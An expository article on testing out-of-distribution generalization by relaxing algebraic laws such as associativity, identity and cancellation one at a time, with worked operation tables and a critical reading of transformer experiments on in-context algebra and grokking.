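# Relaxing structural assumptions one at a time to test out-of-distribution generalization

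## What does it mean to relax one structural assumption at a time?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) testing measures a machine-learning model on cases that the process generating its training data would never, or almost never, produce. Ordinary testing is easier because the test cases come from the same source as the training data. A developer sets aside a random portion of the examples, trains the model on the rest and then scores it on the portion it has not seen. A high score shows that the model performs well on more cases of the same kind, but it reveals little about how the model arrives at its answers.

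A trained model's learned strategy is the procedure it uses, which can be narrower or broader than the rule its designers had in mind. Suppose a network learns addition from examples. Because order does not matter in addition, a network that has seen 3 + 5 can answer 5 + 3 by copying the earlier result. This shortcut never fails on sums, so no random selection of held-out sums will expose it. That order does not matter is a structural assumption, meaning a law or rule that holds for every training task and that a learned strategy may depend on. Relaxing it means removing or weakening that one assumption while keeping the others as far as possible. Testing the network on subtraction would break the shortcut, but subtraction differs from addition in several other ways, so it would be hard to attribute a failure to the loss of that one assumption.

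### Why ordinary benchmarks leave the cause open

Researchers have built many OOD benchmarks and classified the ways data can shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a paper on additive statistical models, uses two categories from an earlier framework called OoDBench+. In a diversity shift, the test inputs come from a region the training data never covered, while the process that generates the data stays the same. In a correlation shift, an accidental association in the training data changes or reverses at test time, as when a cow that always stood on grass in the training photographs appears on a beach. In *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) use coloured digits to make a different distinction. A test digit may have a colour that was absent from training, or the digit and colour may both have appeared in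 training but never together. They doubt that it is reasonable to expect a model to generalize to an entirely unseen domain, and question whether anyone could understand art after seeing only photographs.

Such categories describe how the data changed, but they are not much help when the data changes in several ways at once, as it does in a typical benchmark. Suppose a tumour detector works in one hospital and fails in another, and the hospitals differ in their microscopes, stains and patients. The failure could be due to any one of these differences, any pair, or all three together, and a single accuracy figure isn't enough to tell which of these seven explanations is right. With ten differences, there would be 1,023 possible explanations. Success is hardly easier to interpret, since one change may make the cases harder while another makes them easier.

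One response is to create the shift within a single dataset. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) used about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes in which the task is to predict where road users will go next. They score each scene on one property, such as the number of nearby road users that do not affect the car's decisions, and hold out the scenes at the extreme for testing. Because recording format and data quality stay fixed, they describe the induced shift as the only variation. When they split the scenes by the number of irrelevant road users, a standard measure of error in the predicted final position rose by an average of 21 percent across five predictors, compared with less than 1 percent under a random split.

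This is much better than comparing two hospitals, but "the only variation" is too strong. The researchers withheld the 15 percent of scenes with the most irrelevant road users, and also deleted those road users from the test versions. The test therefore compared busy scenes with deletions to quieter scenes without them, and busy scenes probably also differ from quiet ones in their junctions and speeds. The predictors' collision rate fell by 22 percent, plausibly because the deletions left fewer things to hit. Sorting natural data by one property also sorts it by any properties correlated with that one.

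Experimenters can avoid much of this by writing the rules of the tasks themselves. They build a graded family, a set of tasks ordered by which structural assumptions each one satisfies, and move from a task where some law holds to one where it fails. They can keep the symbols, the length of the questions and the frequency of each answer the same. If accuracy does not fall, the learned strategy did not need that law, at least under the conditions tried. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise says that claims of robustness for models that learn by trial and error should extend no further than the conditions evaluated. If accuracy falls, the strategy may have depended on the law, but removing the law may instead have made the answer impossible to work out. To rule that out, experimenters have to check the ceiling accuracy,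 the best score that any method could reach with the information given.

A law can also hold throughout training without the model using it. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on operations such as clock arithmetic and the composition of permutations. Each operation has an identity, an element e that leaves any element combined with it unchanged, as 0 does in addition. Questions involving e are easy for a person, but the networks' accuracy on them rose in step with their accuracy on everything else. When the researchers kept some element g out of training altogether, no network could reliably work out that combining g with e gives g.

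That last result is weaker than it looks, because the simpler networks received each element as a separate arbitrary input, and nothing in training connected the input for g with the answer g. Kvinge and colleagues leave open whether the networks lacked the concept or the researchers' methods missed it. They did find faint evidence that the networks learned that order doesn't matter. On clock arithmetic with 100 elements, the networks learned to give matching answers to swapped questions sooner than to other pairs of questions with equal results. A model therefore may not rely on every law its training data obey, and finding out which ones it relies on requires a test.

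### Six algebraic structures

Algebra offers an unusually clean graded family, because a whole task fits in a small grid. Fix a set of n elements and an operation that takes two of them, a and b, and returns an element a ∗ b of the same set. The number n is the order. Let a choose the row and b the column, write a ∗ b in the cell where they meet, and the grid contains everything there is to know about the operation. Three laws matter most:

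- Associativity: (a ∗ b) ∗ c = a ∗ (b ∗ c) for every a, b and c, so brackets make no difference.
- Identity: some element e satisfies e ∗ a = a ∗ e = a for every a.
- Cancellation: if a ∗ b = a ∗ c then b = c, and if b ∗ a = c ∗ a then b = c. In a finite grid this amounts to every element appearing exactly once in each row and each column, as in a sudoku without the boxes. Mathematicians call such a grid a Latin square.

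*Digital Finite Group Theory* (García Morales, 2026) defines a magma as any operation of this kind, with no laws required, and obtains the other five structures by adding laws.

| Structure | Associativity | Identity | Cancellation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magma | not required | not required | not required | rock, paper, scissors, with a ∗ b as the winning move |
| Semigroup | required | not required | not required | a ∗ b = a |
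| Monoid | required | required | not required | multiplication modulo 4 |
| Quasigroup | not required | not required | required | subtraction modulo 4 |
| Loop | not required | required | required | a five-element grid, given below |
| Group | required | required | required | addition modulo 4 |

"Modulo 4" means keeping only the remainder after division by 4, so 3 + 2 gives 1. Many textbooks define a group by associativity, an identity e and inverses, where the inverse of a is the element that combines with a to give e. For finite grids, this definition and the one used here describe the same objects. Commutativity, the law a ∗ b = b ∗ a, is not in the table because any of the six structures may have it or lack it.

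Structures weaker than groups arise in ordinary settings. Zhang and colleagues prefer monoids to groups when they describe how images can change, because some changes don't behave like rotations. Rotating an object far enough returns it to where it started, so every rotation has an inverse, but enlarging the largest object in a collection does not turn it into the smallest. A method that assumed a group would therefore make a false assumption about size.

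Algebraic laws rule out almost all possible grids. García Morales counts 4,294,967,296 magmas of order 4, or 178,981,952 if grids that differ only in the names of their elements count once. Of the four billion labelled grids, 3,492 are associative, 576 obey cancellation, and 16 do both. An experimenter who fills in a grid at random will therefore almost certainly break every law at once, and a model's failure on that grid would be as hard to interpret as the failure in the second hospital.

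Researchers can also relax one rule at a time in formal grammars and games. A formal grammar is a set of rules that decides which strings of symbols belong to a language. For example, two rules define the language containing ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on: every a comes before every b, and the numbers of a's and b's are equal. A researcher can break the ordering rule by starting a string with b, then check whether a model still balances the counts, which would be rule extrapolation. The Chomsky hierarchy also sorts whole languages into ranked classes by the machinery needed to recognise them. In games, a rule variant changes one rule or one starting condition. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back rank but leaves their moves alone, so it should hurt a player who relies on memorised openings more than one who calculates. One advantage of algebra over both grammars and games is that anyone can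 check by hand which laws a change to a small grid has broken.

### A grid with four changed cells

Addition modulo 4 has the rows 0123, 1230, 2301 and 3012. Rows 0 and 2 meet columns 0 and 2 in four cells, which contain 0 and 2 in one row and 2 and 0 in the other. Exchange the 0s and the 2s in those cells and leave the other twelve cells alone:

| ∗ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **2** | 1 | **0** | 3 |
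| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | **0** | 3 | **2** | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

By most statistical descriptions, hardly anything has changed. The elements are the same, each of the four answers still fills four cells, and the two grids differ in a quarter of their cells, though other measures of distance give a different impression. The operation is also still commutative, because the grid is symmetric about its diagonal, and cancellation still holds, because each row and column contains every element once.

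The new grid no longer has an identity, because no single element leaves all four unchanged. In ordinary addition, 0 leaves everything unchanged. In the new grid, 0 leaves 1 and 3 unchanged but swaps 0 and 2, while 2 leaves 0 and 2 unchanged but swaps 1 and 3.

The operation is also no longer fully associative. For example, (0 ∗ 0) ∗ 1 = 2 ∗ 1 = 3, but 0 ∗ (0 ∗ 1) = 0 ∗ 1 = 1. In general, a ∗ b is a + b, plus 2 if a and b are both even, all modulo 4. Checking the eight patterns of odd and even shows that (a ∗ b) ∗ c and a ∗ (b ∗ c) are equal exactly when a and c are both odd or both even, and otherwise differ by 2. Associativity therefore holds for 32 of the 64 ordered triples.

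Mathematicians who study quasigroups use this same count. *Maximal nonassociativity via fields* (2019) defines an associative triple as a choice of x, y and z for which (xy)z = x(yz), and notes that a quasigroup of order n always has at least n of them. An operation therefore can't lose associativity completely while it keeps cancellation. Quasigroups that reach the minimum are rare at small sizes, with one at order 9 and none at orders 2 to 8. Associativity is thus a matter of degree, and the modified grid is half associative.

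Weaker versions of the law offer another kind of intermediate setting. *On semigroups and groupoids with minimal probabilistic spectrum* (2026) considers several, including the left-alternative law, x(xy) = (xx)y, and the flexible law, x(yx) = (xy)x. The modified grid satisfies the flexible law because the first and third elements in that law are the same, so they are both odd or both even. It breaks the left-alternative law, as the example with 0, 0 and 1 showed.

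The modified grid has one more regularity, which shows that breaking a law does not guarantee an irregular task. Two numbers from 0 to 3 can be combined by writing them in binary (00, 01, 10, 11) and comparing their digits, with 0 where the digits match and 1 where they differ. The four numbers form a group under this operation, which programmers call XOR. Swapping 0 and 2 in its answers produces exactly the modified grid. A model that could compute XOR and make that swap would get all 16 cells right, even though the modified operation is not associative and has no identity element.

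### Laws that cannot be removed alone

The four swaps were meant to relax one assumption but removed two. No other choice of swaps would have avoided this, because removing associativity from a group of order 4 always means losing cancellation or the identity as well.

The reason is that few loops exist at small orders. *Non-associative Loops for Holger Bech Nielsen* reports that every loop with four or fewer elements is a group, and that the only two of order 4 are addition modulo 4 and the XOR operation. The smallest loops that are not groups have order 5. One example has an operation table with the rows 01234, 10342, 24013, 32401 and 43120. Its identity is 0 and it obeys cancellation, but it is not associative, since (1 ∗ 1) ∗ 2 = 0 ∗ 2 = 2, whereas 1 ∗ (1 ∗ 2) = 1 ∗ 3 = 4. Every element is its own inverse, because combining it with itself gives 0. *Introduction* (2009), a paper on non-associative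 loops with two-sided inverses, reports one such loop of order 5, 33 of order 6 and 2,333 of order 7, counting loops that differ only in the names of their elements as the same.

The five-element loop still doesn't remove associativity alone, because it also lacks commutativity (1 ∗ 2 is 3, but 2 ∗ 1 is 4). The only commutative loop of order 5 is addition modulo 5, which is a group. Dropping associativity while keeping commutativity, cancellation and the identity therefore requires going up to order 6. One example comes from a round-robin tournament in which six teams, numbered 0 to 5, play each other once over five rounds. Each round takes the number of the team that plays team 0 in it. Let a ∗ b be the round in which a and b play, and let a ∗ a be 0. This operation satisfies all three laws but is not a group, because a group in which every element is its own inverse must have an order that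 is a power of 2.

Going to larger grids does not free every law. The identity, for instance, can never be dropped alone, because *On semigroups and groupoids with minimal probabilistic spectrum* relies on a standard fact: an associative quasigroup is already a group. The proof is short. Pick any element a. Cancellation puts every element in every row, so some e satisfies a ∗ e = a. It also puts every element in every column, so any b can take the form y ∗ a for some y. Then

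b ∗ e = (y ∗ a) ∗ e = y ∗ (a ∗ e) = y ∗ a = b,

and e leaves every b unchanged from the right. The mirror image of the argument gives an f that leaves everything unchanged from the left. Since f ∗ e must equal both f and e, the two are the same element. Associativity enters at the single step where the brackets move, and with cancellation it is enough to bring the identity back.

Cancellation is the only one of the three laws that an experimenter can remove from a group of order 4 while keeping the other two. Multiplication modulo 4 is associative and commutative, with 1 as its identity, but cancellation fails because 2 × 0 and 2 × 2 both equal 0. Switching to multiplication also makes the answers uneven. The answer 0 fills eight of the 16 cells, so a model that always guesses 0 scores 50 percent, while constant guessing on addition modulo 4 scores 25 percent. Comparing raw accuracy on the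 two tasks would therefore not separate the effect of losing cancellation from the effect of the uneven answers.

Most pairs of simple equations are free of this kind of entanglement. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) settled every implication among the 4,694 simplest equations that a magma can satisfy, those that use the operation at most four times. Of some 22 million possible implications, 37.12 percent hold, but most of these start from 1,496 equations that can hold only in a set with a single element, where every equation is true. Without those equations as premises, the share drops to about 8 percent. Finite grids, which are what experiments use, are slightly more entangled than infinite ones, with at least 820 further implications. The trouble inside a group comes from laws acting together, and from two laws, cancellation and the existence of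 an identity, that the survey doesn't cover because they are not equations of this sort.

Relaxing exactly one assumption at a time is therefore sometimes impossible, though an experimenter can come close. The practical remedy is to compute which laws each test grid satisfies, and to what degree, and to report every difference from the training tasks, including the intended one.

### Transfer tests and learnability comparisons

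An experimenter can use a graded family of tasks in two ways. In a transfer test, the experimenter trains a model on one member of the family and tests it on another without retraining, to study the strategy that particular model has acquired. In a learnability comparison, the experimenter trains a new model on each member and compares the final accuracies or the amount of training each one needed, to study how well each task suits a type of model and a training method.

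A transfer test must give the model some evidence about the new operation. Without it, a network that has memorised addition modulo 4 will score exactly 75 percent on the modified grid, because 12 of the 16 cells are unchanged. That score measures only the overlap between the two grids, not whether the network has learned any algebraic laws. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) put this evidence in the prompt. Their model reads a sequence of up to 200 worked products and then completes another one. Letters stand for the elements, and the researchers reassign the letters in every sequence, so memorising any one grid is useless. They trained the model on groups with at most ten elements and then tested it on unfamiliar groups, semigroups, quasigroups and magmas.

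The modified grid shows what an experimenter can learn from the errors in such a test. Let a model that has trained only on groups see every cell of the grid except one, and ask for the missing cell. Consider three strategies that never fail on a group:

| Question | Correct answer | By cancellation | By the identity shortcut | By moving brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ∗ 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 ∗ 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

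Cancellation finds the one element missing from the row and gets both 0 ∗ 0 and 2 ∗ 2 right. The identity shortcut relies on the fact that in a group, a single product such as 0 ∗ 1 = 1 proves that 0 is the identity. This does not hold in the modified grid, where the shortcut wrongly gives 0 for 0 ∗ 0. It gets 2 ∗ 2 right by luck, since 2 ∗ 0 = 0 makes 2 look like the identity. Moving brackets rebuilds the question from known products by assuming associativity, and it gets both answers wrong. Since 1 ∗ 3 = 0, it computes 0 ∗ 0 as 1 ∗ (3 ∗ 0) = 1 ∗ 3 = 0, and it likewise computes 2 ∗ 2 as 1 ∗ (1 ∗ 2) = 1 ∗ 3 = 0.

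An error on 0 ∗ 0 alone would not show whether the identity or associativity was responsible, just as in the example of the two hospitals. The second question distinguishes between them. When laws are too entangled to remove one at a time, well-chosen questions can partly make up for the lack of a cleaner grid. A real model may mix several strategies, or fall back on one when another gives no answer, so an experimenter would want many such questions and grids before drawing a conclusion.

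The modified grid is too small for comparing learnability, because any network can memorise its 16 cells. With larger grids, the researcher trains each model on some of the cells and tests it on the rest. In a magma filled in at random, the training cells carry no information about the test cells, so even the best possible model can only guess. A gap between groups and random magmas is therefore certain in advance, and the useful comparisons are between structures whose test cells can be inferred from the training cells.

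The two designs can give different results, and the difference helps explain why a model failed. A model trained on groups might fail badly on an enlarged version of the modified grid while a fresh model learned it easily, perhaps by finding something like XOR with two answers renamed. We could then attribute the first model's failure to the strategy it had acquired. If the fresh model also struggled, the task itself would more likely be the cause, and the transfer failure would be much weaker evidence about what the first model had learned from groups.

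## Which algebraic laws can be dropped before a model trained on groups fails?

The small network that Todd and colleagues trained on groups was almost perfect on unfamiliar groups and on a semigroup, reached at most 50 percent on quasigroups, and scored close to zero on magmas. These scores probably don't mean that the network needs associativity but can do without cancellation and an identity. No method could have scored well on random magmas, and of all the strategies the researchers tested, the network was worst at the one that depends on associativity.

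### Symbols with no fixed meaning

Each training example is a sequence of 200 facts such as "ab = c", and the network learns by predicting each next symbol. The facts come from eleven groups. Eight are cyclic groups with 3 to 10 elements, which work like clock arithmetic. The other three are dihedral groups, with 6, 8 and 10 elements. A dihedral group consists of the rotations and reflections that leave a regular polygon looking the same. It is not commutative, since reflecting a square and then turning it by 90 degrees gives a different result from turning it first.

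To build each sequence, the researchers picked one group at random, often added others as long as the total stayed within 16 elements, and gave every element its own letter. They reassigned the letters for each sequence, so g might stand for the identity in one and a quarter turn in the next. The network is a four-layer transformer, the design behind today's language models.

Much of this task can be solved by copying, without algebra. With 200 facts in the sequence, about 90 percent of questions have already appeared in the same or reverse order; with 50 facts, 45 percent have. To test for more than copying, the researchers removed both xy and yx from the rest of the sequence before asking for xy. Accuracy on these held-out questions stayed low early in training, then rose abruptly and ended near 100 percent, though larger groups needed more facts. Mixing several groups in a sequence made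 training harder but tended to raise held-out accuracy, perhaps because copying could solve fewer of the questions.

### Five strategies and their tests

Several procedures can lead to the same correct answer, so Todd and colleagues listed five ways to answer xy and built 400 test sequences for each, containing the facts that the strategy needs:

- Copying finds xy earlier in the sequence and repeats the answer.
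- Commutative copying finds yx and repeats its answer.
- Identity recognition finds a fact such as cy = c, which in a group proves that y is the identity, and answers x.
- Cancellation gathers the letters that belong to the same group as x and y, then crosses out every letter that answers another question beginning with x or ending with y. If one letter is left, it must be the answer.
- Associative composition chains three facts. From gd = y, xg = f and fd = z, it follows that xy = x(gd) = (xg)d = fd = z.

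The tests for the last four exclude exact duplicates of the question, and those for the last three also exclude its reverse. The table shows the network's percentage accuracy at different sequence lengths.

| Strategy | What it relies on | 5 facts | 50 facts | 100 facts | 200 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | a question always has the same answer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Commutative copying | commutativity | 92 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
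| Identity recognition | an identity, and cancellation | 94 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Cancellation | cancellation | 57 | 97 | 92 | 76 |
| Associative composition | associativity | 65 | 60.2 | 56.5 | 40 |

At 50 and 100 facts, the network scores between 92 and 100 percent on every strategy except associative composition, where it scores about 60 percent. The paper calls this partial learning of associativity, but that may overstate the result. Eliminating impossible answers often leaves two or three candidates, and a guess between two is right half the time. The associative test does not rule out such guesses, so the score is weak evidence that the network ever uses associativity.

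The researchers also wrote a program for each strategy and ran the programs in the table's order on 2,000 held-out sequences, with each program attempting only what the earlier ones had not solved. Averaged over sequence lengths, identity recognition solved 28.7 percent, cancellation another 39.1 percent and associative composition another 16.9 percent. The network averaged 87.3 percent. Even if it correctly answered every question that the identity and cancellation programs solved, it must also have correctly answered about three-fifths of the rest. Either associativity or elimination followed by a guess could explain some of those answers.

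Training runs with different numbers of layers give another reason to doubt that the network needs associativity. One four-layer network scored 85.9 percent on the associative test and one eight-layer network scored 51.6 percent, yet both reached 99.4 percent on held-out questions overall. A network can therefore do much worse on the associative test without losing accuracy on groups.

### Evidence from inside the network

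A high score on a targeted test shows that the network can answer questions of that kind, but not that it uses the strategy the test was designed to detect. To check whether it does, Todd and colleagues altered the network's internal activity and observed how its answers changed. They did this for every strategy except associative composition, for which the evidence was too weak to pursue.

For copying, they looked at attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier symbols to the current one. They recorded each head's output on a sequence where copying would work, spliced it into a run where copying was impossible, and measured how much the probability of the copied answer rose. One head in the last layer raised it by 0.91 on average, and no other head raised it by more than 0.08. The same head also does commutative copying, with an effect of 0.48. If both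 xy and yx are in the sequence, it copies from xy.

This head repeats the reversed answer even in groups where order matters. On dihedral sequences containing yx but not xy, the symbol it promoted most was the one it was attending to 97 percent of the time, but was the correct answer only 32.5 percent of the time. In the three dihedral groups, between 33 and 57 percent of pairs of different elements commute, so a head that always copied the reversed answer would often be wrong. According to Todd and colleagues, other mechanisms refine the prediction. The network can thus use a head that relies on commutativity even when its training data often break that law, provided something else corrects the errors.

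Identity recognition combines two effects. One head raises the probability of both letters in the question, since if one is the identity, the other is the answer. The copying head lowers the probability of the letter that earlier facts mark as the identity, which leaves the other letter as the most likely answer. The researchers also found a direction in the network's internal activity that separates questions involving the identity from all others. Pushing the activity along that direction on 5,000 questions that did not involve the identity made the network answer with one of the question's own letters 99.2 percent of the time. When they also inserted a false fact marking the left-hand letter as the identity, the network chose the right-hand letter 96.1 percent of the time. Marking the right-hand letter instead, with the same push, made it choose the left-hand letter only 79.6 percent of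 the time.

By contrast, Kvinge and colleagues' networks showed no sign of treating the identity specially, possibly because each symbol kept the same meaning throughout training, so the networks could do well without a general rule for recognising an identity.

For cancellation, the researchers looked for two sets inside the network, the letters that belong to the group and the letters the network has ruled out. They trained a filter to isolate the activity representing the group's letters, then copied that activity from one sequence into another. If the filter was right, the network should give the answer implied by the first sequence's group and the second sequence's ruled-out letters. It did so 99.8 percent of the time. A similar filter for the ruled-out letters also worked almost perfectly, but only after the researchers excluded questions involving the identity, which fits the evidence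 that the network handles those questions separately.

These skills appear in a regular order during training. The network first learns which letters belong together, then learns to copy, and then learns to copy in reverse. Identity recognition and cancellation improve together, perhaps because both involve lowering the probability of a letter. Performance on the associative test rises last.

### What the magma score can show

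The structures held out of training were three of the five groups of order 8, a semigroup, quasigroups and magmas. Commutativity was never a structural assumption of the task, because the training set included non-commutative dihedral groups. Success on the held-out non-commutative group therefore does not show that the network can cope with losing commutativity.

Randomness in the tables explains the low score on magmas more simply than any missing law does. If each cell of a magma of order n is filled independently and uniformly at random, any letter a method predicts for an unseen cell is right with probability 1/n. The highest possible expected accuracy on held-out questions is therefore 1/n, or 12.5 percent for order 8.

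A method that always answers with one of the magma's own elements also averages exactly 1/n, so the network can't score much below the ceiling unless it sometimes gives an answer outside the magma. A score near zero could mean that it did, or that the researchers used few tables and the network happened to do badly on them. Either way, the fall from near 100 percent to near zero is almost all due to the task, so we learn very little from it about which laws the network had relied on.

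Copying needs no algebraic law, only that the same question always has the same answer, so it should still work on magmas whenever the question has appeared before. But Todd and colleagues report lower accuracy on quasigroups and magmas than on groups, even when they allowed copying. Some of that loss is expected because the network also copies the answer to the question with its two elements swapped, which is usually wrong in a random table.

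### A semigroup without a name

The near-perfect score on the semigroup is hard to explain. Semigroups are associative, but associative composition was the network's weakest strategy. Cancellation cannot explain the score either. A finite associative structure with cancellation is a group, so if the semigroup was not a group, cancellation must fail somewhere in it. A strategy that rules out every answer already used in the same row or column will then sometimes rule out the correct one.

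Multiplication modulo 8 is associative, but for 48 of its 64 products the correct answer also appears elsewhere in the same row or column. A network that relied strictly on elimination, ruling out any answer already in the row or column, would reject the right answer for each of those 48 once it had seen the rest of the table. Recognising 1 as the identity would correct only eight of them.

Other semigroups are much easier. In the semigroup where every product is the same element, the model would always be right if it gave the most common answer. If a ∗ b is always a, the answer is always one of the two letters in the question, and the network already has a head that promotes both. The model could succeed in either case without using associativity.

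The choice of semigroup therefore matters a great deal, but the researchers do not name the one they used. Their appendix mentions only a "custom implementation" for semigroups, quasigroups and magmas. Its definition of a semigroup includes groups, so readers cannot tell from it whether cancellation failed. Without the semigroup's multiplication table, nobody can calculate how well a simple rule, such as copying the most common answer, would have done. The model may be able to use associativity, but its semigroup score isn't good evidence that it can.

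### Why do quasigroups stay at 50 percent?

For quasigroups the ceiling is high. The researchers generated them with a standard method for drawing random Latin squares, so a table has no regularity to exploit beyond cancellation, but cancellation is enough. Take a single table of order 8 and ask for x ∗ y. Each of the seven wrong answers occurs once elsewhere in row x and once elsewhere in column y, and seeing either cell rules it out. With xy and yx removed, 62 cells remain. The chance that 200 facts drawn uniformly from them miss both cells for a particular wrong answer is

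(60/62)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0014.

Multiplying by seven gives about a 1 percent chance that any wrong answer survives, so elimination by row and column leaves only the correct answer about 99 percent of the time. With only 50 facts, it does so about a fifth of the time, though guessing among the remaining candidates would bring overall accuracy to roughly half. The network's best score on quasigroups, at 200 facts, is therefore about what this method would achieve with 50. Even if the facts in each sequence had been split between two tables of order 8, the method would score about 88 percent.

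Yet the network can eliminate answers in quasigroups. When Todd and colleagues restricted the test to questions where cancellation leaves a single answer, accuracy rose to as much as 100 percent at around 50 facts, matching accuracy on the groups used in training. They conclude that cancellation is a general mechanism that works wherever the data have the necessary property. This is their clearest evidence that a learned strategy can transfer when the law it needs still holds, even if other laws do not.

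At 200 facts, nearly every held-out question about an order-8 quasigroup belongs to that restricted set, so the network can't get nearly all of the set right and still score only 50 percent overall. Either the network gets worse at cancellation as the sequence grows, or the restricted set is easier in some other way.

The scores on groups suggest the first possibility, since accuracy on the cancellation test falls from 97 percent at 50 facts to 76 percent at 200. But a network that solved 76 percent of the questions that can be answered by elimination would still score about 75 percent on quasigroups, so this decline could explain only half of the shortfall.

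It may not explain even that much, because the long test sequences are probably unusual. In the printed example, every fact comes from the relevant row or column. A group of order 8 has only 14 such facts, so a sequence of 200 built this way would repeat each about 14 times, compared with about three times in an ordinary sequence. Heavy repetition does seem to hurt this network. On the cyclic group of order 3, whose table has nine cells, accuracy starts to fall after 25 facts. On ordinary sequences from groups of order 8, accuracy is nearly perfect at 200 facts, although elimination is available as often as in quasigroups. The decline may therefore reflect repetition rather than length, and quasigroup sequences repeat their facts no more than the ordinary sequences from groups of order 8 do.

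False evidence of an identity is another possible cause of failure. Like the grid with four changed cells, a quasigroup can contain a fact such as xb = b without having an identity. For a question about x and y in a random quasigroup of order 8, 26 of the other cells could supply such a fact about one of the two letters, each with a probability of about one in eight. A sequence of 200 facts will include at least one of these about 95 percent of the time. Todd and colleagues found that inserting one false identity fact into a group sequence typically made the network answer with one of the letters in the question. Steering the network's activity away from the identity direction restored the correct answer 97 percent of the time.

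This would explain why a network that can eliminate answers still goes wrong, but it predicts more failures than were observed. If one false fact were usually enough to cause a wrong answer, accuracy at 200 facts should be well below 50 percent. Most of the 50-fact sequences should also contain such facts, yet the network did well on them. Perhaps false facts do more harm when repeated, or when the evidence for elimination is spread across a longer sequence, but the published results do not show whether either is true.

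Another possibility is that the network uses some regularity of groups that the five tests missed. In a group, associativity lets facts outside the relevant row and column constrain the answer. Weak evidence from many such facts could make up for imperfect elimination, but in a quasigroup it would usually favor wrong answers. The low scores on the associative test are evidence against this explanation, but weaker evidence than they seem, because scores on that test also fall with length and the test may have the same problem with repetition.

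The network's errors could help to separate these explanations. If its wrong answers are letters from the question, that would point to false identities. If they are letters that are not in the question but that the facts had already ruled out, that would suggest that elimination is failing or that another strategy is interfering. Training a new network on quasigroups would show whether this kind of network can learn to use all 200 facts.

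A test on non-associative loops would be even more decisive, because false identity facts cannot occur in them. If a ∗ b = b = e ∗ b, cancellation gives a = e. The researchers tested no loops, so they never removed associativity while keeping the other two laws. If their network scored near 100 percent on non-associative loops of order 8, its trouble with quasigroups would most likely come from the missing identity. If it scored near 50 percent again, it would probably depend on associativity in some way that the targeted test did not detect.

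## Do operations with fewer algebraic laws take longer to learn?

Todd and colleagues tested a network that had trained only on groups. To compare how hard different kinds of operations are to learn, researchers instead train a new network on each kind. In *Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2026) found that operations with fewer laws did not consistently take longer to learn, even though laws let a network infer some answers from others. The easiest operations lacked one of the three laws they studied, and operations with all three were about as hard as operations with none. The number of distinct facts a network has to learn probably explains this better than the laws do.

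### Learning long after memorizing

Grokking is generalization that arrives long after a network has memorized its training examples. The network's accuracy on held-out examples stays low, sometimes for most of the training run, and then rises steeply. Power, Burda and colleagues described the effect in *Grokking* (2022), where they trained small transformers on part of the table of an operation such as addition modulo 97 and tested them on the rest.

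Later work linked the delay to changes inside the network. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a transformer trained on modular addition learned to represent each number with sines and cosines, in effect as an angle, so it could add two numbers by adding their angles. A network can memorize sums without such a scheme, but it needs one, or something equally general, to answer sums it has never seen.

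Even in the original experiments, the number of laws did not determine which operations a network could learn. Subtraction modulo 97 is neither associative nor commutative and has no two-sided identity, yet the transformers generalized on it. They did not generalize on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within the training time allowed, even when trained on 95 percent of the table. A short formula determines every answer in that table, so high accuracy was possible, but the networks failed to find the pattern. Subtraction and this polynomial differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which difference mattered.

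### Eight numbers that define an operation

Notsawo and colleagues used algebras because they wanted a family in which they could vary the laws systematically. In the narrow sense used here, an algebra has addition and multiplication, and multiplication distributes over addition, so u(v + w) = uv + uw and (v + w)u = vu + wu. The complex numbers a + bi are a familiar example. If a and b are numbers modulo 7, there are 49 such numbers, and i² = −1 becomes i² = 6.

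Because multiplication distributes, the four products of 1 and i settle all the others. Writing a + bi as (a, b), those four products are:

| × | 1 | i |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| i | (0, 1) | (6, 0) |

For example, (2 + 3i)(4 + i) = 8 + 14i + 3i², which is 5 modulo 7. The eight numbers in the table form the structure tensor, where C_ijk is the k-th coordinate of the product of the i-th and j-th basis elements. Any eight numbers from 0 to 6 define an algebra on 49 elements, so there are 7⁸ = 5,764,801 possible tensors.

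Each law becomes a set of equations on these numbers:

- Commutativity: C_ijk = C_jik for all i, j and k.
- Associativity: Σ_k C_ijk C_klm = Σ_k C_jlk C_ikm for all i, j, l and m. The left side is one coordinate of (a_i a_j)a_l and the right side is the same coordinate of a_i(a_j a_l), where a_1 and a_2 are the basis elements.
- A unit, the usual name for an identity in an algebra: there are numbers λ₁ and λ₂ for which λ₁a₁ + λ₂a₂ leaves both basis elements unchanged from either side.

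With two basis elements, associativity comes to 16 equations, which is much quicker than checking all 117,649 ordered triples.

This encoding was in use before it was applied to grokking. In *A Neural Network for Semigroups*, Balzin and Shminke (2021) encoded five-element associative tables as tensors of zeros and ones, hid half the cells and trained a network to fill them in, with a penalty for violating associativity. The completed table was associative in 82 percent of cases but matched the original in only 14.5 percent, partly because a half-filled table can have several associative completions. A network trained to reproduce the original tables did worse, with 58 percent of its completions associative and 10 percent matching the original.

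Associativity alone therefore does not always determine the held-out products, but the distributive law constrains them much more. Even an algebra that breaks all three laws in the list is determined by eight numbers, so an ideal learner could work out the held-out products, which is impossible for a random magma.

### Five categories and an unexpected winner

Three laws, each present or absent, give eight categories, but in dimension 2 three of them are empty. Suppose an algebra has a unit, 1, and let e be a second basis element. Its square must be some combination α + βe, so

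(a + be)(c + de) = (ac + αbd) + (ad + bc + βbd)e.

Swapping the two factors doesn't change the product, so the algebra is commutative. It is also associative, because the only case left to check is the product of three e's, and (ee)e and e(ee) both equal αe + βe². A two-dimensional algebra with a unit is therefore always commutative and associative, so removing either law also removes the unit.

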